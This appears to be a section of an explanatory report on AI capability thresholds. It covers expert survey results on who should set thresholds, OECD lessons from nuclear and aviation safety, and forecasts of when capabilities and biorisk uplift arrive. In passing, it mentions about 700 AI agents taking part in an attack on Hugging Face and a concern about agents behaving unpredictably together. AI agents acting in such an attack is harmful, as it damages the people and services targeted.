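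American policy has since returned to voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Companies can keep that promise without agreeing on which abilities the controls should guard against.

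## What surveyed experts say about thresholds and when they expect them to be crossed

California's SB 53 and Europe's Code of Practice both let AI companies choose their own capability thresholds. Experts seem to dislike that arrangement. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to rate 98 statements about thresholds. The specialists disagreed most strongly with the statement that companies alone should set them.

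The researchers invited 379 people in September and October 2024. Of these, 268 belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the other 111 were AI researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits. In all, 166 people took part, and 116 of them finished the survey. They rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), so an average of 1 means "somewhat agree".

| Statement | Average rating |
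|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a system has crossed a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the process of setting thresholds | 1.54 |
| Governments should be able to enforce the required response | 1.46 |
| Thresholds should allow for uncertainty, for example through safety margins | 1.38 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics and others should set thresholds | 1.08 |
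| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Governments and companies should set thresholds together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| Companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The third row from the bottom gives the example of governments setting outer bounds while companies choose individual thresholds. On average, the experts neither supported nor opposed this approach, which is close to Europe's.

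The surveyed experts wanted outsiders to be able to verify whether a threshold had been crossed. Almost a third had no view either way on whether thresholds should be numerical, even though outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "significantly help". The experts also agreed that the limitations of existing tests, on which verification would depend, make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate (1.21).

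None of the 98 statements addressed whether thresholds are a good idea. Schuett and colleagues warn that their questions may have implied that they are, and some respondents expressed doubts in written comments. The ratings are good evidence of how these specialists would design a threshold, but they can't show whether thresholds focus effort, because that depends on what companies and regulators do.

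### What a company should do after a crossing

Schuett and colleagues write in their summary that most respondents wanted companies to disclose crossings to the public and other key stakeholders, but did not agree on what else companies should do. The detailed ratings show more agreement. Respondents thought a company whose model crosses a capability threshold should add safeguards (1.23) and tell its board (1.20), an independent public body (1.16) and the government (1.04). They gave less support to public disclosure of any crossing (0.81).

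Respondents were more divided about pausing development. The statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses averaged only 0.50 and was among the most disputed in the survey. Average support was higher, at 0.83, for pausing when the company can't put adequate safeguards in place, and higher still, at 1.27, when a model crosses a red line, which the survey defined as an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. Most respondents therefore accepted that some dangers should stop development, but they disagreed about whether an ability is reason enough to stop if safeguards might contain it.

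A pause when safeguards are inadequate is roughly what Anthropic promised until February 2026. The survey didn't ask what a company should do if its rivals might not pause. Respondents also agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for a given level of ability (1.13), so two respondents could support the pause but disagree about when it should start.

### Compute, and the view from business

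The most divisive statement was that some thresholds should use training compute. It averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.97, close to the 1 that an even split between "somewhat agree" and "somewhat disagree" would give. Respondents did agree that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable (mean 1.20).

Some of the disagreement was between private-sector respondents and everyone else. Respondents outside the private sector supported using compute to pick out systems for closer scrutiny (0.79), while those inside it leaned slightly against (−0.17). Private-sector respondents were also less supportive of notifying an independent public body when a threshold is crossed (0.50 versus 1.33) and less concerned about the limitations of tests (0.67 versus 1.45). They may be less concerned because they know more about the tests or because they have more to lose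 if a regulator distrusts the tests.

Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, and they shouldn't be taken to represent frontier developers. The researchers invited people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but none of the 54 respondents who agreed to be named gave one of those affiliations or a Chinese one. Two-thirds of the respondents who said where they lived were in the United States, Britain, France or Canada.

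The list includes Karnofsky and Lennart Heim, whose arguments for capability and compute thresholds appear earlier, and Schuett helped write the paper that compares the three types of threshold. The survey is therefore not an independent check on that literature. It also predates every crossing at Anthropic and OpenAI described above, and respondents might answer differently after the Hugging Face breach.

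### The public consultation

The OECD also invited anyone to answer six open questions online between July and October 2024. Only 45 people responded, including Heim and Hooker, who had already published opposing views on compute thresholds. Of those who discussed compute, 26 wanted to combine compute thresholds with other kinds, three thought compute was enough by itself, and four strongly opposed using it.

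Fourteen respondents suggested thresholds based on where a company deploys a system and how many people it reaches. For systems that cross a threshold, respondents most often asked for continuous monitoring and testing (15 people) and rules on accountability and liability (13). Counting mentions is a poor way to find dangers that most people have overlooked. One person raised the danger that several AI agents might together behave in ways that are hard to predict from training them separately, and less than two years later, about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

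### Lessons from reactors and aircraft

In February 2025, the OECD and AISI held an event linked to the Paris summit that brought together AI developers, regulators and people from older industries. OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025) lists among the speakers Véronique Rouyer of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency and Peng Wei, an aerospace engineer at George Washington University. The OECD's account attributes its lessons to the participants as a group.

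They doubted that AI could copy the precise risk limits used in aviation, because AI systems keep changing, have few past incidents to learn from, and can be used for almost anything. Confirming a failure rate of one in a billion flight-hours by observation alone would take about three billion hours without a failure, but aviation engineers can instead calculate the rate from an aircraft's parts. For example, if a plane is lost only when three independent systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 1,000 hours, the risk per hour is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. Nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of an AI model.

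Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing thresholds for it. This is a good reason to start discussing AI thresholds before the evidence is complete, but it is not a good reason to expect an early number to be accurate. Participants also thought that a threshold is useful only if somebody can assess a system against it.

Another warning was against applying the same standard to every danger when the evidence differs. Cybercrime, for example, is well documented, while the risk from autonomous AI is newer. This complicates Koessler's argument that a common unit of risk would let a company divide its safety resources consistently, since an estimate of expected deaths may be fairly reliable for one danger and close to a guess for another.

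Participants noted that developers were converging on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. This helps rivals know what to expect of one another, but the participants worried about groupthink and wanted regular reviews against a wider range of harms. They also noted that any threshold involves a judgment about how safe is safe enough, and that a precise probability can hide that judgment.

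### Forecasting the date

A developer that needs months to build safeguards has to start before its models become dangerous, so it would help to know when that will be. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of 339 experts about AI, including people from industry and academia (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). It also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

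Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task, measured in human working time, that any AI model would complete with an 80 percent success rate by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median prediction was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, 18 minutes short of the experts' median prediction for the end of the year.

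The experts' forecast implies that the time horizon would double about every seven months. Suppose a developer had set a threshold at three hours and needed six months to build safeguards. At that rate, its models would reach the threshold in late November, so it would plan to start work in late May. METR's result came out about two weeks before then. Anthropic had already built the model when the survey opened, so in this case the forecasters only had to predict what a test of an existing system would show.

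The same panel had underestimated progress before. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress, and reports similar errors on three older tests. A reader commented under the post that there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had solved three between them, which makes the jump look less dramatic.

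Forecasters don't always underestimate progress. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly followers of their website AI Digest. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the predictions with the results. Some of the questions were about the ratings in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so they test unusually directly whether people can foresee a threshold being crossed.

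| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Best score on simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on a set of real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| Will OpenAI's cyber rating rise from low to medium? | 60% chance | Yes |
| Will its autonomy rating rise from low to medium? | 65% chance | Yes |
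| Will its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks rise from medium to high? | 30% chance | Yes |

These forecasters were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They predicted test scores fairly well and even overestimated one. Their 30 percent forecast for weapons risks looks worse, but one result can't show it was wrong, since an event with a 30 percent chance should happen about three times in ten.

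Forecasting when a company's threshold will be crossed also requires predicting the company's decisions, since OpenAI first applied its High biology rating as a precaution. The survey also included a question on whether OpenAI's rating for persuasion would rise, but nobody could score it because OpenAI removed the category from its framework in April 2025.

Forecasters also revise their longer-term dates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* reports that during 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved their predicted dates for human-level general AI later, and that in 2026 they moved them earlier. A regulator who had based a timetable on their predictions would have needed to revise it twice.

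### Forecasting the harm

Epoch AI takes OpenAI's High rating as a sign that forecasters had underestimated how much models help non-experts with biology. The laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices in 2025 suggests that forecasters overestimated it. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the trial's results before they came out (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27 percent of novices with AI would complete the three central tasks, but only 5.2 percent did. Virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40 percent, and superforecasters came closest, with 16 percent. These groups were small, so the differences between them may be due to chance.

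Experts can therefore underestimate how soon AI will score highly on tests and overestimate how soon it will help novices. It may be sensible for a regulator to assume that thresholds based on test scores will be crossed early, but thresholds based on what novices can achieve could be crossed later than experts expect. After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7 percent of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030. The 2030 figure is just above the 10 percent that Karnofsky suggested counting as substantial for a much harder task.

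Surveys can also help estimate how much a capability would raise risk. The same forecasters gave a median 0.3 percent chance of a large, human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, and 0.7 percent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed a different panel of experts, whose median estimate of the yearly risk of such an outbreak rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent if models gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

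But the medians don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters initially put the risk for 2028 at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high. If a government decided to accept a yearly risk of 0.5 percent, the second group would say the world had already passed that level, while the first might see no problem even if AI made an outbreak 50 times as likely. The range narrowed considerably after the forecasters saw the trial's results and one another's answers, but agreement reached this way isn't necessarily accurate.

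### Whether governments will act

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked its panel when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. Those who expected early action thought Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview showed that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability. Those who expected later action argued that voluntary restraint by companies would replace government action, so Anthropic's decision could also be a reason to expect a later restriction.

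On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute didn't count this as a restriction on release, because Anthropic had already released both models.
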